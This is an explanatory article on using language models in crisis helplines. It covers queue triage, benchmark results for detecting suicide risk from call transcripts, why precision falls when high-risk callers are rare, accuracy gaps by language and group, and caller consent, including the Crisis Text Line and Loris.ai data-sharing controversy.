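# Privacy, interpretability and human review when language models are used in crisis helplines

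## Helplines, risk assessment and where a language model fits in

A crisis helpline is a service that people in distress can phone, text or message to reach a trained listener. The person who makes contact is the caller, even if they only type, and the person who answers is the counsellor, who may be an employee or a volunteer. People contact helplines about grief, loneliness or drug use as well as suicide, but the counsellor still has to make a risk assessment, which is a judgement of how likely the caller is to attempt suicide or come to serious harm, and how soon. Triage is deciding who gets help first and how urgently.

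Some helplines are exploring whether large language models (LLMs) can take on parts of this work. An LLM, such as the one behind ChatGPT, is trained on large amounts of text and can classify, summarise and write text. A helpline that uses one must protect its conversations, make sure staff can see why the model rated a caller as it did, and have people review the model's decisions.

### One contact from start to finish

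The 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline is a good example because it publishes its rules in unusual detail. It is a US network of more than 200 independent centres that have shared the number 988 since July 2022. The federal health agency SAMHSA oversees it, and the nonprofit Vibrant Emotional Health runs it.

According to *Suicide Prevention* (2026) by GAO, the congressional audit office, people who contact the helpline first choose from a menu between a local centre and a Spanish-language service, and those who phone can also transfer to a line for veterans. A separate service for LGBTQ young people, which closed in July 2025, is running again, according to KFF's *988's LGBTQ Service Rebounds After a Year-Long Trump Administration Shut Down* (2026). The network then routes phone calls by the caller's approximate location, texts by area code, and web chats by a zip code entered in a short survey.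 If no local counsellor answers within about two minutes (five for texts and chats), the contact moves to a national backup centre. Spanish-language contacts stay in their queue however long the wait, because the backup centres work only in English.

This sequence does not depend on how much danger the caller is in. 988 Lifeline's *988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline Minimum Standards for Crisis Contact Centers* (2025) forbids centres to triage by risk as a way of managing a shortage of counsellors. Crisis Text Line, a US text helpline with its own number, took the opposite view and compared itself to an emergency room. According to an account in Caring Magazine from around 2017, an algorithm read each caller's first three messages and moved callers who seemed suicidal to the front of the queue. When volume rose fourfold in the two days after an election, those callers waited 39 seconds on average.

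988 counsellors must ask every caller whether they have had thoughts of suicide in the past few days and whether they have done anything to harm themselves today. 988 Lifeline's *Lifeline Suicide Safety Policy (2024)* recommends asking within roughly five minutes, or five to seven messages. If the caller has had such thoughts, a fuller assessment covers desire to die, intent, capability, past attempts, and "buffers", meaning whatever helps to keep the person safe. Policy Research Associates, a US research firm, describes counsellors sorting callers into low, mild, moderate and higher risk.

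Helplines define imminent risk, their highest risk category, differently. In Crisis Text Line's *Embracing AI to Save Lives*, an older post, a caller is at imminent risk if they have thoughts of suicide, a specific plan, access to the means, and a timeframe of 24 hours or less. This is close to a checklist that a program could conceivably fill in. Under 988 Lifeline's definition, a person is at imminent risk if the counsellor believes that, without action, they are likely to seriously harm or kill themselves in the very near future. A model can estimate what a counsellor would conclude, but the counsellor's own belief determines whether this definition is met.

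When the danger is less immediate, the counsellor and caller may write a safety plan, which lists warning signs, ways of coping and people to turn to. When a caller is at imminent risk, the *988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline Suicide Safety Policy* (2024) requires the counsellor to look for the least invasive step that will keep the caller safe, and allows sending emergency services without consent only as a last resort. A supervisor must be reachable at all hours, and a supervisor reviews each decision to request emergency services afterwards, ideally within 72 hours.

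Staff use the record of a contact after it ends. Centres must offer two follow-up conversations to anyone who had suicidal thoughts in the previous 24 hours, the first one to three days after the contact. If someone complains, or the centre later learns of a serious event, 988 Lifeline requires staff to review the transcript, the recording and the counsellor's documentation. An error in a summary can therefore mislead the next counsellor and, later, an investigator.

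### How much demand there is

By the spring of 2026 the 988 network had received more than 23 million contacts, about two-thirds of them phone calls, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *4 Years Later, 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline Shows Successes* (2026). Growth has probably slowed, though the published figures cover different periods. GAO's *National Crisis and Support Hotlines* reports a 23% rise in the fiscal year that ended in September 2025. Pew found an 11.5% rise between the first quarters of 2025 and 2026, while KFF's *988 Enters Its Fourth Year as Demand Grows* (2026) reports that volume in March 2026 was 15% higher than a year earlier. 988 is only part of American provision. NRI's *Profiles Report* (2026) counts 573 crisis contact centres, which answered over 7.9 million contacts in 2024.

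Text messages have grown fastest. GAO found that the monthly number of texts to 988 rose from 33,279 in July 2022 to 119,747 in September 2025, while phone calls rose from 245,905 to 460,264. SAMHSA officials told GAO that written contacts also take longer, which delays counsellors in accepting new ones. In older data from SAMHSA's *988 Lifeline Performance Metrics*, contacts with the network's service for LGBTQ young people took an average of about 12 minutes by phone, 31 by chat and 50 by text.

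These differences affect how much a ranking model could help. 988 Lifeline's *In-State KPI Report July 2026* (2026) shows that the average wait for a phone call that month was under 50 seconds in every state and territory. Reordering such a short queue makes little difference on an ordinary day. For texts, the monthly average wait has ranged from 44 seconds to more than 12 minutes, and a good ranking could make a large difference during a surge. A language model can also read texts directly, without a transcription step that could add errors.

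More counsellors would shorten the queue as well, but centres struggle to find them. Pew Charitable Trusts reports that in a survey covering 77% of US centres, 71% of those that responded had staffing problems. State officials told GAO that the causes were stress, uncompetitive pay and round-the-clock hours.

If a new tool goes wrong, it could also weaken a service that may be preventing suicides. Between July 2022 and December 2024, suicide deaths among Americans aged 15 to 34 were 11% below the number projected from earlier trends, and the gap was wider in the states that used 988 most. PolicyLab's *Meeting Adolescents' Mental Health Needs Through 988 and Crisis Support* (2026) rightly adds that this does not prove 988 was the cause.

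### The places a model can take

A language model can be used at almost any point in a helpline contact. The table lists these points in chronological order and shows who sees the model's output first.

| Task | What the model reads | What it produces | Who meets the output first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking the queue | The caller's first messages | An order of priority | Nobody, if the order changes automatically |
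| Speaking to the caller first | The caller's messages or speech | Greetings and opening questions | The caller |
| Assessing risk during the conversation | The conversation so far | A risk level or a flag (a mark that the caller is at high risk) | The counsellor or a supervisor |
| Suggesting replies | The conversation so far | A draft, or an example from an earlier conversation | The counsellor |
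| Writing the summary | The whole transcript | A draft record | The counsellor |
| Assessing risk afterwards | The whole transcript | A risk level or a flag | A supervisor or follow-up staff |
| Checking quality | Finished conversations | Scores or comments | A supervisor |
| Training counsellors | A trainee's messages | A simulated caller's answers, or feedback | The trainee |

The last column matters most for safety. A counsellor can ignore a poor suggestion, but a caller whom the model wrongly ranks low waits and may give up without any member of staff seeing the mistake. A helpline can have people follow up after the ranking, as Crisis Text Line did. In an interview carried by Tri States Public Radio (2020), Nancy Lublin, then the helpline's chief executive, described the algorithm as the first of three levels, followed by a counsellor with about 30 hours of training and then paid supervisors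 who watched every conversation. However, these counsellors and supervisors can only help once the caller has reached the front of the queue.

The Dutch suicide prevention helpline 113 has worked on two of the other tasks, suggesting replies and checking quality. CWI's *How AI can improve 113 Suicide Prevention's counselling services* describes two tools built by Salim Salmi, a researcher at that Dutch institute. One is a model that estimates which sentences in a chat helped the caller. The other is an assistant that finds relevant passages in past chats and shows them to a counsellor who is stuck, which 113 tried with its staff. Salmi wants there always to be a person between the AI and the caller.

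If a model speaks first, the caller does not reach a person, at least for the opening minutes. Centres in the 988 network may not use an automated attendant for phone calls or let untrained staff answer them. The rule on automated attendants seems aimed at "press 1" menus, and it is unclear how it would apply to a model that talks. Callers are already wary of reaching a machine. *Exploring Applications of AI in the Crisis Line Sector* (Crawford, Earle and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which people on crisis chats often asked whether they were talking to a human or a robot.

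### Fine-tuning and the measures of accuracy

A general-purpose LLM can attempt any of these tasks from written instructions alone. A helpline can also fine-tune the model by training it further on examples of one task, such as past conversations paired with the risk level that counsellors chose. This may make the model better suited to how callers write, but it also uses their conversations as training material, so privacy matters as much as technical considerations when deciding whether to fine-tune.

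People use four measures to test a model that flags callers, and an example makes them easier to follow. Suppose 1,000 people contact a helpline and 50 of them are at high risk. The model flags 40 of those 50 and 95 of the other 950.

- Sensitivity is the share of truly high-risk callers that the model flags: 40 of 50, or 80%.
- Specificity is the share of callers not at high risk that it correctly leaves unflagged: 855 of 950, or 90%.
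- Precision is the share of flagged callers who are truly at high risk: 40 of 135, or about 30%.
- The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and sensitivity, 2 × precision × sensitivity ÷ (precision + sensitivity). It runs from 0 to 1 and comes to about 0.43 here.

A model with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity is wrong in seven of every ten flags because high-risk callers are rare in this example. If 200 of the 1,000 callers were at high risk, the same sensitivity and specificity would give a precision of 67%. A precision figure from one helpline therefore may not hold at another. Accuracy, the share of all callers that the model classifies correctly, is misleading here because a model that never flagged anyone would score 95%, compared with 89.5% for the one described. The F1 score avoids this problem, but it gives missed high-risk callers and false flags the same weight, and few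 helplines would consider them equally bad.

All four measures also depend on knowing who was truly at high risk, and usually nobody knows. Callers to 113 are anonymous, so Salmi could not find out what happened to them and relied on questionnaires from before and after the chat. American centres also lack data on outcomes, according to Pew. In practice, "truly at high risk" often has to mean that a counsellor or an expert thought so, and a model that scores well has learned to reproduce those judgements, including the mistaken ones.

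### Why the three requirements are harder to meet here

In ordinary health care, a clinic can usually explain how it uses data, give the patient time to decide, get a signature, and write later if something changes. Callers to 988 don't have to give a name, age or date of birth, and the network promises not to share identifying information outside it without consent. This protects callers, but it also means that a helpline may be unable to contact them later to ask about a new use of an old conversation. The conversation may still name a school, an employer or an ex-partner. Some callers are minors, since text and chat make the service easier for adolescents to reach, and the counsellor may not know which ones. Someone in acute distress is also poorly placed to weigh terms of service.

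It is also difficult for counsellors to see why a model rated a caller as it did. A doctor who doubts a risk score can compare it with the patient's history and test results, but a counsellor often has only the ongoing conversation and perhaps a minute to spare. Any explanation has to be short enough to read between messages and plain enough for a volunteer with about 30 hours of training. Because outcomes are mostly unknown, counsellors rarely learn whether a flag that puzzled them was right.

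Time also limits human review. GAO notes that some counsellors handle more than one text or chat at a time, so the person meant to check the model may be busy with another crisis. Later review is easier to organise and can improve future decisions, but a supervisor who finds a missed warning three days afterwards may be too late to help that caller.

### How little anyone knows about actual use

No one has reliable figures on how many helplines use AI or what they use it for. Crawford and colleagues at the Centre for Addiction and Mental Health in Toronto call the extent of this use "unknown" in their August 2026 protocol for a scoping review (a survey that maps the research on a subject). Their searches in spring 2026 found 4,685 records, or 3,380 without duplicates. They planned to finish screening these by September and expect results by winter 2027.

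Their review will cover any system that learns from data, including older ones such as ranking algorithms, and will separate tools in routine use from pilots and proposals. It excludes chatbots with no link to a helpline and includes only primary research available in English, although the team is searching for organisations' own reports as well as journal articles. The review will miss a helpline that buys a summarising tool and publishes nothing about it. Crawford and colleagues expect to find technical performance better described than fairness or long-term use. They have some reason to expect this, since an earlier review of LLMs in suicide prevention found that only a third of the studies discussed ethics.

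## How accurately models assess risk from helpline conversations

Researchers usually test these models by giving them transcripts of recorded calls that someone has already rated for risk, then counting how often the model reaches the same rating. The best models do about as well on this test as trained counsellors who read the same transcripts. The models' usefulness to a working helpline would depend on who gave the original ratings, what the transcripts leave out and how rare high-risk callers are.

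### PsyCrisisBench

Deng, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models in Crisis Detection*, built a test called PsyCrisisBench from calls to the Hangzhou Psychological Assistance Hotline, a free 24-hour service in China. From the 21,527 calls in 2023, they took 270 high-risk calls and matched them with 270 others by time of call, gender, marital status and type of call. A speech recognition program transcribed the recordings, and people then removed identifying details. The calls averaged 33 minutes and the transcripts about 6,500 words.

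Each model answered yes or no on whether the caller in each transcript was depressed, had suicidal thoughts, had a suicide plan, and was at high risk overall. The researchers tested 64 models from 15 families, including GPT, Claude, Gemini, Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek. They tested every model with written instructions alone, and tested the 38 that could handle long enough texts again with four worked examples. For comparison, two trained counsellors each read half of the transcripts, without the recordings or the original ratings.

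The table gives F1 scores with 95% intervals. The last column gives the score for answering yes for every call, calculated from the number of calls with each label.

| Question | Best model | Counsellors | Yes to every call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depressed mood | 0.709 (0.686–0.731), Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.729 (0.688–0.767) | 0.60 |
| Suicidal thoughts | 0.880 (0.865–0.895), Doubao 1.5 Thinking Pro | 0.910 (0.886–0.932) | 0.72 |
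| Suicide plan | 0.779 (0.756–0.802), Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.772 (0.725–0.815) | 0.53 |
| High risk overall | 0.907 (0.891–0.921), QwQ-32B | 0.897 (0.870–0.923) | 0.67 |

The models and the counsellors scored too closely to separate on plans and overall risk. The counsellors were slightly ahead on the other two questions, though the intervals overlap there as well. The comparison slightly favours the models, because each "best model" was chosen after scoring as the highest scorer among about a hundred combinations of model and instructions. The models' intervals are also too narrow, because the researchers ran each model on the calls three times and pooled the answers as if they came from 1,620 calls instead of 540. The counsellors had no training in judging risk from a transcript alone, and Deng and colleagues suggest that they may have overlooked details in such long texts.

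The question about overall risk is also easier than it looks. Under the Hangzhou helpline's scoring rule, only a caller with suicidal thoughts can count as high-risk. Of the 305 calls in which the caller had suicidal thoughts, 270 are high-risk and the other 35 are in the comparison group. A rater who identified suicidal thoughts perfectly and marked every caller who had them as high-risk would score 0.94, higher than both the models and the counsellors. PsyCrisisBench therefore barely tests whether a model can tell which callers with suicidal thoughts are in most danger, which is the hard part at a helpline where many callers have such thoughts.

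The models also read whole calls, which presumably include the counsellor's questions about suicide and the caller's answers. The scores therefore mainly reflect how well the models assess risk after a conversation. A model that ranks a queue from the first three messages has much less information.

### Results with newer models

The winners in the table date from spring 2025 or earlier. Researchers have tested newer models, but on other kinds of text. *CRADLE BENCH* (Byun, Lipschutz and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models on 600 Reddit posts that mental health professionals had labelled. The labels covered seven kinds of crisis, including active and passive suicidal thoughts, domestic violence and child abuse, and whether each crisis was ongoing or past. Claude Sonnet 4 got the complete set of labels right for 82.2% of posts, GPT-5 for 81.8% and Gemini 2.5 Pro for 78.2%. A majority vote of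 the three was right for 84.5%.

These scores may slightly overstate how well Claude and GPT-5 performed, because in the final check of the labels, experts reviewed only posts where the human labels had differed from those two models' answers. Gemini's score leaves out 14 posts that a content filter blocked. A helpline would have to plan for such blocking, since the blocked messages may well be among the most serious it receives.

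*DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) tests what models do once they have recognised a crisis. It ran 25 frontier models on 718 conversations in which clinicians had written the user's messages, and scored the replies against checklists. The best model met 88.4% of the criteria, weighted by importance, and the median model met 71.4%. The clinicians' own replies met 98.7%. In 35.3% of the conversations where a model met every criterion for recognising the crisis, it left out at least one action the clinicians had specified for connecting the person with help. A helpline that wants a model to suggest replies therefore can't rely on the model's score for detecting risk.

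### What the labels mean

The reference labels in PsyCrisisBench come from the counsellors who took the calls. After each call, the counsellor completed a standard questionnaire about the caller's mood, suicidal thoughts, plans and history, and a fixed scoring rule turned the answers into the four labels. A high F1 score therefore means that a model's labels closely match the counsellors'. If a model detects a warning that the counsellor missed, the model's answer is scored as wrong.

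The human score of 0.897 for overall risk also measures how well counsellors who read a transcript agree with a colleague who heard the caller and could ask questions. Only one counsellor read each transcript, so the study can't measure how often the two readers would have agreed with each other.

Most other helpline studies use similar risk labels but define them differently. Su, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Acoustic Features for Identifying Suicide Risk in Crisis Hotline Callers*, used 525 calls to a helpline in northwest China and took the risk level from the counsellor's assessment. A caller with suicidal thoughts but no plan counted as low-risk in that study, but could count as high-risk in Hangzhou if enough other risk factors were present. Comparing scores from two such studies is therefore a poor way to rank models.

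For *Assessing Suicide Risk in Arabic Crisis Helpline Calls*, Ma, El Hachem and colleagues (2026) worked with Lebanon's national helpline, whose counsellors record five items from a standard scale of suicidal thoughts. The researchers rated a call as high-risk if any of the three most severe items was present, so one wrongly recorded item can make a label wrong. They also found that, of 171 transcripts that matched more than one entry in the helpline's database, 17 had entries that contradicted each other.

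### Callers followed for a year

The helpline at Beijing Huilongguan Hospital can check its risk ratings against later outcomes because it contacts callers again over the following 12 months and asks about suicide attempts. *An Exploratory Deep Learning Approach for Predicting Subsequent Suicidal Acts* (Song, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) reports that 746 (8.4%) of 8,838 callers from 2015 to 2017 attempted suicide or died by suicide within that period. The researchers added 803 callers with no such behaviour to make a roughly balanced set, then trained a model on up to the first half hour of each recording. The model is a speech model, not an LLM, but the study is useful because it compares the model with the helpline's own scale, on which counsellors score 12 risk factors and treat a total of 8 or more out of 16 as high-risk.

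On 310 test callers, half of whom had gone on to suicidal behaviour, the counsellors' scale had a sensitivity of 78%, a precision of 61% and an F1 score of 0.69. The best of the study's nine models had a sensitivity of 85%, the same precision and an F1 score of 0.71, but six of the others did worse than the scale. Flagging every caller would have scored 0.67, only slightly less than either method. The published percentages imply that the scale and the best model each flagged about half of the callers who did not go on to suicidal behaviour. If they performed as well on all 8,838 callers as on the test callers, only about one in eight of the callers they flagged would have gone on to suicidal behaviour.

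The team has since improved on this in *Affective and Cognitive Distortions-Aided Suicide Risk Prediction for Long-Form Speech* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2026), which combined the sound of the caller's voice with the words and added detectors for emotion and for distorted patterns of thought, such as all-or-nothing thinking. On 1,494 calls from the same helpline and period, again about half of them followed by suicidal behaviour, the model reached an F1 score of 0.79 and an accuracy of 79%. If 8.4% of callers go on to suicidal behaviour, and the model is equally accurate for them and for other callers, about one in four of its flags would be correct.

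An LLM has been tested on these outcomes only in a small trial. In *Deep Learning and Large Language Models for Audio and Text Analysis*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2024) had one model summarise each call and then gave the summary to GPT-4, along with examples from six other callers. On 46 test callers, 20 of whom had gone on to suicidal behaviour, GPT-4 had a sensitivity of 90%, a specificity of 62% and an F1 score of 0.75. Without the examples, its sensitivity fell to 45% and its specificity rose to 96%. Because adding a few examples made GPT-4 flag many more callers, a helpline would need to test the exact instructions it planned to use.

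Chen and colleagues also report that the counsellors' scale scored only 0.49 and that averaging it with GPT-4's rating gave 0.76. These figures may be unreliable. The published percentages for the scale fit 37 callers, not 46, and the same scale had scored 0.69 in the larger study. The interval for GPT-4's F1 score is wide, from 0.59 to 0.87. The length of the follow-up is also unclear, since the paper mentions 12 months in one place and a schedule of calls ending after 90 days in another.

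The lower scores here than in Hangzhou are unsurprising, because predicting behaviour over a year is harder than agreeing with a person's judgement of a call that has just ended. The outcome is also an imperfect test of a risk assessment, because the helpline tries to change it. If a counsellor recognises the danger and the help prevents an attempt that year, the correct warning is counted as a false positive. A 12-month outcome also can't show whether a model can identify callers in immediate danger, which is what a counsellor most needs to know during a call.

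### What a transcript loses

Callers show some of their distress through tone, pauses and crying, and a plain transcript omits them. Speech recognition also makes mistakes, especially when a caller is sobbing or two people speak at once.

In *Speech-based Psychological Crisis Assessment using LLMs*, Chiba, Luo and colleagues (2026) tried to restore some of the vocal information that transcripts lose. They used 154 calls to a Chinese helpline, about 100 hours of audio, which two experts had sorted into no crisis, low crisis and medium-to-high crisis. One program transcribed each call. A second model generated short descriptions of the voice from the recording, such as "trembling voice" or "low volume", and the researchers inserted these next to the words. In one example, the caller says they had to move out of a school dormitory. The words alone could be neutral, but the added description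 includes obvious sobbing.

An LLM fine-tuned on these enriched transcripts reached a macro F1 score (the average of the F1 scores for the three crisis levels) of 0.802, compared with 0.761 without the descriptions of voice. This four-point gain is plausible but uncertain, because the researchers tested on five portions of about 31 calls each, and the scores varied between portions with a standard deviation of six to nine points. Splitting the calls into five-minute pieces, which gave the model more examples to learn from, raised the score by ten points. Training the model to write rationales as well added less than two points.

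How the sound is given to a model also seems to matter. A model that took in the audio directly scored only 0.551 after similar training, and a simpler classifier based on acoustic measurements scored 0.471. Describing the sound in words probably worked better because the LLM had already learned what sobbing means, and 154 calls are too few to teach a model this from scratch.

An LLM without fine-tuning scored 0.371 on the enriched transcripts, which is close to guessing among three levels. On PsyCrisisBench, the best model without fine-tuning or examples reached 0.896 on overall risk, probably because the task was different. Chiba and colleagues asked the untuned model to score the caller's emotions, behaviour and thinking on a clinical form and add up the results, and it then had to distinguish a mild crisis from no crisis. PsyCrisisBench involved the much easier task of separating suicidal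 callers from callers who mostly had no suicidal thoughts.

Deng and colleagues suggest two reasons why models did poorly on mood in PsyCrisisBench. The models had no access to tone of voice, and general-purpose models may treat ordinary sadness as depression, while the helpline uses a strict psychiatric definition. The second reason is probably more important, because a small model fine-tuned on 520 of the helpline's earlier calls improved from 0.607 to 0.805 on mood, well above the two counsellors, without any audio.

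### What happens when high-risk callers are rare

Half of the calls in PsyCrisisBench are high-risk. This balance is convenient for comparing models, but it is very different from a helpline's normal traffic, so precision on this test set is a poor guide to precision in daily use.

If the 270 high-risk calls were all the high-risk calls among the 21,527 that the helpline received in 2023, about 1.25% of calls were high-risk, or 125 in every 10,000. On a balanced test set, a model with a sensitivity and specificity of 90% would have a precision of 90% and an F1 score of 0.90, which is close to the best result in PsyCrisisBench. Among 10,000 helpline calls, the same model would correctly flag about 112 of the 125 high-risk calls and wrongly flag about 988 of the other 9,875, so its precision would be about 10%.

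This assumption is rough. Deng and colleagues do not say that they used every high-risk call of the year, and the 21,527 calls include silent calls, calls under a minute, harassment, requests for information and repeat calls, all of which they excluded from their study. If the 270 calls were all the high-risk calls that year, the share among real conversations must be higher than 1.25%, and if there were more, it must be higher still. The table shows how the same model's result changes with the share of high-risk calls.

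| Share at high risk | Where the share comes from | Flags per 10,000 | Correct flags | Missed | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25% | Hangzhou, all calls received | 1,100 | 112 | 12–13 | 10% |
| 2.5% | Hangzhou, if only half of the calls counted | 1,200 | 225 | 25 | 19% |
| 8.4% | Beijing, suicidal behaviour within 12 months | 1,672 | 756 | 84 | 45% |
| 30% | Lebanon, calls in the high-risk test | 3,400 | 2,700 | 300 | 79% |
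| 50% | PsyCrisisBench | 5,000 | 4,500 | 500 | 90% |

The table probably overstates how well anyone can predict the Beijing outcome, since no model there came near 90% on both measures.

Small differences in specificity matter a great deal when high-risk callers are rare. With 270 comparison calls, a measured specificity of 90% has a 95% interval from about 86% to 93%. If 1.25% of calls come from high-risk callers, a model would flag about 1,500 of every 10,000 calls at 86% specificity and about 800 at 93%. Specificity would have to be almost 99% for half of the flags to be right, and showing that a model had reached that level would take a far larger test set than PsyCrisisBench.

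A model with a precision of 10% can be useful, because a caller it flags would be about eight times as likely to be at high risk as a caller picked at random. Whether that is good enough depends partly on how much staff time each flag takes. But a helpline that read "90%" in a test report and expected nine in ten flags to be right would greatly overestimate the model's precision. It would do better to run the model on a few weeks of ordinary calls first, without showing staff its flags, and count them.

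### Errors by language, age and group

A model can have high overall accuracy because it works well for most callers, yet still work poorly for some. There is a little evidence on whether accuracy differs by language, and almost none on whether it differs by age, gender or other groups.

Deng and colleagues translated the Hangzhou transcripts into English and ran one of the best models, QwQ-32B, on both versions. With worked examples, its F1 score for overall risk fell from 0.907 to 0.891, and the other three scores fell by two points or less. But the conversations were originally Chinese, and the translation deliberately replaced Chinese cultural references with English equivalents, so the result is weak evidence of how the model would do with callers in Britain or the United States.

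Translating helpline calls from Lebanon into English seemed to help models identify high-risk callers. Ma and colleagues fine-tuned five LLMs on transcripts in Levantine Arabic, the region's spoken dialect, and again on English translations of the same calls. They tested how well the models detected high risk on 60 calls, 18 of which were high-risk. Four of the five models found more of the 18 in English than in Arabic, and the fifth found the same number in both. Llama 3.3 70B had the best overall result in English, finding 16 and wrongly flagging 6 of the other 42 calls. AceGPT 70B, a model built for Arabic, had the best overall result in Arabic, finding 12 and wrongly flagging 3. With so few calls, the 95% intervals for sensitivity are wide, 67–97% in English and 44–84% in Arabic, so the advantage of English could be chance.

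Before fine-tuning, AceGPT found none of the 18 high-risk calls in Arabic. Its accuracy was still 70%, because 70% of the calls were not high-risk. A helpline that works in a language other than English should therefore ask for a model's sensitivity in that language before trusting a general claim of accuracy. It should also ask which calls the test left out. In this study, the translation model failed to produce a complete text for 29 of 438 calls, and the researchers dropped these from the comparison. The study also covered only calls of five to ten minutes, much shorter than the average call in Hangzhou or Beijing.

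The clearest warning about age comes from a single case in Beijing. Chen and colleagues describe a 13-year-old girl who sounded hopeless and confused about her life but did not state a clear intent or plan. Her risk was rated low to moderate, at 6 out of 16, by both the counsellor's scale and GPT-4, and she later attempted suicide. The researchers think adolescents may need their own models and criteria, but they did not analyse errors by age or gender, and their test set of 46 callers was too small for such an analysis to show much. PsyCrisisBench compares models by size, cost and language but does not break down results by demographic group either.

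A model's accuracy probably differs between groups of people, because the signs of risk differ. *Explainable AI for suicide risk detection* (Grimland, Liberman and colleagues, 2025) examined 17,564 chats with Sahar, an Israeli helpline, to find themes associated with explicit suicidal thoughts. Hopelessness and past suicide attempts were the strongest signs in every group. Loneliness was a consistent sign among women, while a feeling of not belonging mattered more among men. In the analysis by age, loneliness was a sign only for people over 40. A model that learned mainly from young women's chats could easily give the wrong weight to what an older man says. Sahar also answers in Arabic, but the study covered only Hebrew chats, as Ma and colleagues point out.

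One response is to build a model for a narrower group. *An Explainable Artificial Intelligence Text Classifier for Suicidality Prediction* describes a model for a German helpline, trained on chats with callers aged 14 to 25. Such a model may suit those callers better, but a general helpline would need to know a caller's age before it could choose the right model.

Fairness tests on general mental health models do not measure whether a model misses more high-risk callers in one group than in another. *TRUSTMH-BENCH* (Xiong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, by changing the stated race, gender, age, religion or social class of the person asking for support and comparing how fluent, professional, empathetic and helpful the replies were.

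Callers' anonymity also makes such differences hard for helplines to measure. Even the carefully prepared dataset that Chiba and colleagues used included the caller's gender for only 99 of 154 calls.

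## What callers agree to when they contact a helpline

Researchers tested models on calls from people in Hangzhou, Beijing and Lebanon who had contacted a helpline because they wanted help. Helplines that let others use such conversations often cite terms that the caller accepted at the start.

Consent means little unless people know what they are agreeing to, are in a fit state to weigh it, and can refuse without losing something they need. Crisis Text Line sends callers a link to its terms at the start of every conversation. Under its *Privacy Policy* (2026), starting a conversation counts as agreement, and anyone who disagrees may not use the service. Callers therefore can't talk to a counsellor without agreeing that researchers may study the conversation. They can text DELETE afterwards if they know about that option, but the helpline can't take back redacted data it has already shared.

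Shout, a British text helpline run by the charity Mental Health Innovations, relied entirely on consent as its legal basis for using callers' data until November 2023. According to its privacy notice, updated in June (Shout, 2026), it now relies mainly on other legal grounds and asks for consent only for extras such as the survey after a conversation. The change is arguably more honest, because Shout no longer treats a message from someone in distress as permission. Callers have no more choice at the start than before, though they can object in writing or text a code word to have their data deleted.

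### Four uses of one conversation

Callers have different reasons to accept or refuse each use of what they write, so a single "I agree" covers too much.

| Use | What happens to the conversation | Would a caller expect it? | Can a caller refuse it and still get help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving help now | A counsellor reads it, and software may read the first messages to rank the queue | Yes, except perhaps the software | No, since this is the help |
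| Supervising counsellors | Supervisors read it during or after the contact | Probably | Rarely |
| Research | Researchers study a redacted copy | Only if they have read the policy | Usually only by asking for deletion afterwards |
| Training models or products | A model learns from a redacted copy, for the helpline or for someone else | Probably not | Usually only by asking for deletion afterwards |

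Supervision is the easiest of the last three to justify, because a supervisor who reads along can improve the help the caller is getting. Supervision is also becoming partly automated. Shout analysed conversations that had left callers dissatisfied and used the results to build a monitoring system that picks out counsellors for extra feedback.

A model that ranks a helpline's queue helps the people waiting now by using what it learned from earlier callers' messages, so helping one caller is hard to separate from using another's data. In *Crisis Text Line, from my perspective* (2022), danah boyd, a technology researcher and founding member of the helpline's board, describes struggling with this for years. First messages could mislead, and the signals in them could be biased, as boyd knew. But some callers were in the middle of a suicide attempt, and boyd concluded that the helpline had a duty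 to keep improving its ranking algorithm, even without callers' direct consent.

Simulated callers raise the same issue. Shout has used redacted conversations to train a model that imitates callers, so counsellors can practise on it. According to Future of Good's *Kids Help Phone to develop GenAI crisis response training tool*, a Canadian helpline planned to build a similar tool from 750,000 conversations with young people. Better training should help future callers, but the people whose conversations were used benefit only if they contact the helpline again.

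Some counsellors use language models in ways that don't appear in any policy. Neville (2025), in *When Help Isn't Fully Human*, interviewed volunteer counsellors at Crisis Text Line and found that some used ChatGPT to proofread their messages or look for advice. One pasted parts of real conversations into it to get suggested replies, which callers had not agreed to by accepting the helpline's terms.

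### Crisis Text Line and Loris.ai

In 2016 Crisis Text Line began a pilot that gave university researchers access to redacted conversations. Its web page for applicants ruled out commercial use with the words "Never ever ever". Timothy Reierson, a former volunteer counsellor, describes what followed in *Commentary on "Protecting User Privacy and Rights in Academic Data-Sharing Partnerships"* (2024). By 29 July 2017 the page redirected to one without that promise. Loris.ai, a for-profit company, was formed on 16 November 2017, and on 10 January 2018 it obtained a licence to use the helpline's redacted transcripts. Nancy Lublin was chief executive of both organisations.

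According to boyd, the board wanted to earn money from training. Counsellors had said their crisis training was useful at work, companies had budgets for such training, and the helpline needed income besides donations. The board refused to sell data outright, although many groups wanted to buy it. Instead it let Lublin start a separate company, kept a significant share in it, and gave it the same kind of controlled access to redacted conversations that researchers had. Some board members hoped for dividends. The plan appealed to boyd because if more people learned these skills, fewer might need a helpline.

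Loris's product was further from this aim than boyd's account of the vote suggests. By March 2018 the company's website offered a trial version of customer service software. BBC's *Mental health helpline ends data-sharing relationship* reports that Loris used the data to help customer service agents understand how customers felt, and that the company later said its AI originated in an analysis of nearly 200 million helpline messages.

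Crisis Text Line says Loris stopped accessing the data in early 2020. That June, its staff raised serious concerns about how the helpline was run. As the new board chair, boyd prioritised those concerns, and the board froze the Loris agreement without ending it.

Politico reported the arrangement on 28 January 2022, and the public reacted furiously. Crisis Text Line replied in *On Mental Health, Data, and Why Your Privacy Matters* that Loris was the only company to have received such data, that the data contained nothing that identified callers, and that outsiders had endorsed the helpline's methods. It cited the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a US privacy group that had called the helpline "a model steward of personal data", and a 2019 paper in the Journal of Medical Internet Research.

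Neither endorsement covered Loris. EPIC (2022) explained on 31 January that its phrase came from a 2018 letter supporting the helpline's application for access to phone location data in emergencies. EPIC had discussed redaction for academic research with the helpline but had not examined the helpline's systems, and nobody had mentioned Loris. It added that no redaction method or terms of service could make the commercial use of helpline conversations ethical. The 2019 paper described only the research pilot. Several members of the data advisory board had co-written that paper, and Pisani, Gallo and colleagues write in *Authors' Reply* (2025) that nobody on the board knew about Loris.

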